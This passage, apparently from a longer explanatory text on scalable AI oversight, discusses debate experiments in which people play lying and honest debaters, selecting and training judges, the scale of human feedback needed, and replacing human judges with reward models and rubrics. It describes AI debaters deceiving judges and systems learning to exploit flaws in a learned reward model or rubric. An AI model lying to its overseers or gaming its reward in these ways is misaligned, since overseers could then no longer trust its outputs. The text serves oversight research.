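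The argument that amplification is safe because it learns from ordinary human reasoning applies mainly to the version where people can read freely, but Christiano's hopes for security depend largely on the version where they can't. Experiments with free reading, such as Ought's, are still useful for both versions, because people who can't divide a question when they can read a whole page won't manage it when they can read only two words.

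### Experiments in which people play the machines

In 2019, AI systems could not hold a real debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed studying the human side by having people play the debaters as well as the judge. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on how people use computers, in which a hidden person plays the machine, except that everyone would know the debaters were people. The experiments would need no machine learning, only skill in designing studies of people.

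A good test question needs a right answer that the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't, and a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The full case for the right answer must take longer to write out than the debate allows, or the honest side could present a proof. The experimenters also have to remove signs of lying that an AI system wouldn't show, such as a nervous voice or a long pause before each made-up claim.

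"AI Safety via Debate" describes a prototype in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One debater lies. Both can draw rectangles and describe what is inside them, and at the end each reveals a single pixel. If the liar calls a dog's floppy ear a pointed cat's ear, the honest debater can ask where its edge is, then argue about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel can show who is right.

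The honest side usually won in informal play. After three rounds of a similar game, Christiano took this as a sign that even low-bandwidth oversight could be enough to identify a picture, though through a process very different from looking at it. Irving and Askell were more cautious because a judge can spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details of the image. A human liar struggles to invent details that fast, but an AI system might not.

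They also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, about whether access to random numbers lets an algorithm solve more problems quickly, even the lay judge who was present believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In the next debate, the judge could interrupt with questions.

That debate was about how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. The liar described a method that moves a small amount from one amplitude to another at each step. The square of an amplitude gives a probability. Each side could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest debater used theirs to establish that the probabilities must always add up to one. A judge who knows no physics can check with simple numbers that the liar's method breaks this rule. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.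 If 0.1 moves from the larger to the smaller, both become 0.7, and 0.49 + 0.49 is only 0.98.

All the judges who read the transcript identified the liar. Irving and Askell offer this as an illustration rather than data, since it was one debate among colleagues. It does suggest that the chance to ask questions may matter as much as a judge's ability.

Good liars are the hardest participants to find for a debate experiment. Scientists practise telling the truth, and if honesty wins only because the liars are amateurs, the experiment provides little evidence about debaters that have trained against each other millions of times. Irving and Askell worry most that a method will pass the test and later fail. They would find a negative result easier to believe, because they expect alignment to become harder as systems become more capable.

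### Finding and training better judges

If ordinary people turn out to be poor judges, researchers could look for unusually good ones. Irving and Askell take their model from the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, with effects that lasted a year or two. Irving and Askell hope to find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

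Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but someone who judges a debate about a transit plan may never find out. Good judges therefore have to be selected using questions with known answers, and nobody had shown that their skill would carry over to questions without them. Knowledge of one subject often doesn't transfer to others, though the ability to weigh an argument might.

Irving and Askell suggest comparing a candidate judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time, or of experts. Each comparison could introduce a different bias. Selecting only people who agree with the majority, for example, would exclude anyone who was right when most people were wrong. Experts are not an obvious choice either, since some research has found that expert political forecasters do worse than non-experts.

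Another possibility is to have a team of judges decide by majority vote. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if the judges make their mistakes independently, a large team is very likely to be right when each judge is right slightly more than half the time, and very likely to be wrong when each is right slightly less than half the time.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
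|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

A vote is risky on questions where most people share a misconception. Discussion might do better because one person who sees the error can explain it to the rest, though a confident speaker could also spread an error.

Experimenters can also change the rules of the debate. People may be better at judging calm, factual statements than emotional ones, or the reverse. Experimenters could also test whether debate weakens prejudice. In one study, researchers sent employers about 5,000 fictitious résumés and found that the applicant's name affected how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so an experimenter could check whether it matters less after a debate.

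Irving and Askell see an advantage over most social science, which tries to describe how people ordinarily behave, because this research aims to get the best judgements people can give. Researchers can therefore train participants, exclude those who do badly if this doesn't bias the results too much, and drop questions that people answer poorly. However, they may only be able to learn that one format is more reliable than another, not how reliable either is.

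### The number of people, and the number of jobs

For a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, Irving and Askell could not rule out needing several thousand participants, or even tens of thousands, to complete millions or possibly tens of millions of short interactions. These include answers to questions as well as debates, and come to roughly a thousand per person. The estimate is a guess about a kind of system that nobody had built.

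The total effort depends on how long each short interaction takes. People took about four seconds to compare two clips of a simulated robot, and ten million interactions at that speed would take 11,000 hours. Judges of the quantum computing debate had 15 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, ten million verdicts would take 2.5 million hours, or 250 hours from each of 10,000 people. Some participants would need training, and others would supervise colleagues or review their reasoning.

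Irving and Askell expected the project to need many social scientists too. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists*, advertised full-time posts for them. A computational cognitive scientist later objected, in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, that readers had taken the paper's title too broadly. The same scientist estimated that there were perhaps zero to two such openings a year, suited to people with a doctorate in a quantitative field who could program and had run large experiments.

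The writer had these qualifications, including an experiment with thousands of participants, and so had reason to look for vacancies. OpenAI and Ought had been hiring around 2019, but by the time of the post the writer knew of only one opening, at DeepMind. An applicant for that job said the early interviews covered neural networks and coding, but not research on people. The estimate is one person's impression of the job market, and it is compatible with Irving and Askell's argument, because a field can need research that hardly anyone is paying for.

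### When a model takes the person's place

The three methods that rely on human verdicts or answers were designed to replace most of the human work with predictions. A reward model makes these predictions in debate and recursive reward modelling, and the predictor H′ makes them in amplification. Christiano and colleagues add that a sufficiently sophisticated trained model might also take over finding useful subquestions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) says in a footnote that the amplification step need not always involve a human.

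Sharma and colleagues and *JudgmentBench* describe how developers have since moved further in this direction, using synthetic data and rubrics alongside human feedback. But a list of methods doesn't show how many of the judgements behind a given system still come from people, or how many of those people are experts.

If a model that replaces human judges is trained on their recorded verdicts, it reflects their judgement to the extent that it correctly predicts their verdicts in new cases. People can check a sample of the model's verdicts, but they can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose the model gives ten million verdicts and makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 cases, or about 1,000 times in all. A random check of 1,000 verdicts would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of these mistakes. People would have to check about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95 per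 cent. Meanwhile, a system trained on the model's verdicts may learn to produce more of the work that the model wrongly approves.

With a rubric, people make the important decisions earlier. Whoever writes the marking criteria for a transit report decides what counts, and a model or a contractor then applies them. Writing a rubric is much like writing a reward function. If the rubric gives marks for a cost estimate and a passenger forecast but none for naming the neighbourhoods that lose service, a careful grader will give full marks to a report that leaves them out. An expert can write a better rubric than a novice, but still has to foresee what will matter. A judge who reads the report itself might notice the omission.

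Marklund and colleagues regard a reward function as a proxy for what the designer wants, whether it is written directly or inferred from people's choices. In their example of inferring one, people choose between two partial records of what happened, each up to a set length, so they have to foresee any harm that would appear later.

If a model takes a role without learning from people in that role, there is less reason to think it represents them, though it may have learned a great deal about human values from text. In amplification, as with recursive language models, such a model would also determine what counts as a good answer.

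The inverse methods leave less room for replacing people with simulations or models. A simulated player can give an assistant practice at building houses, as it did for AssistanceZero, but a simulated passenger has only the goals somebody gave it, so it can't reveal what residents want from a tram line. Similarly, if a language model writes the reward function, inverse reward design would recover the model's interpretation of what the designer meant. The designer would still have to watch the resulting behaviour and judge whether it was right.
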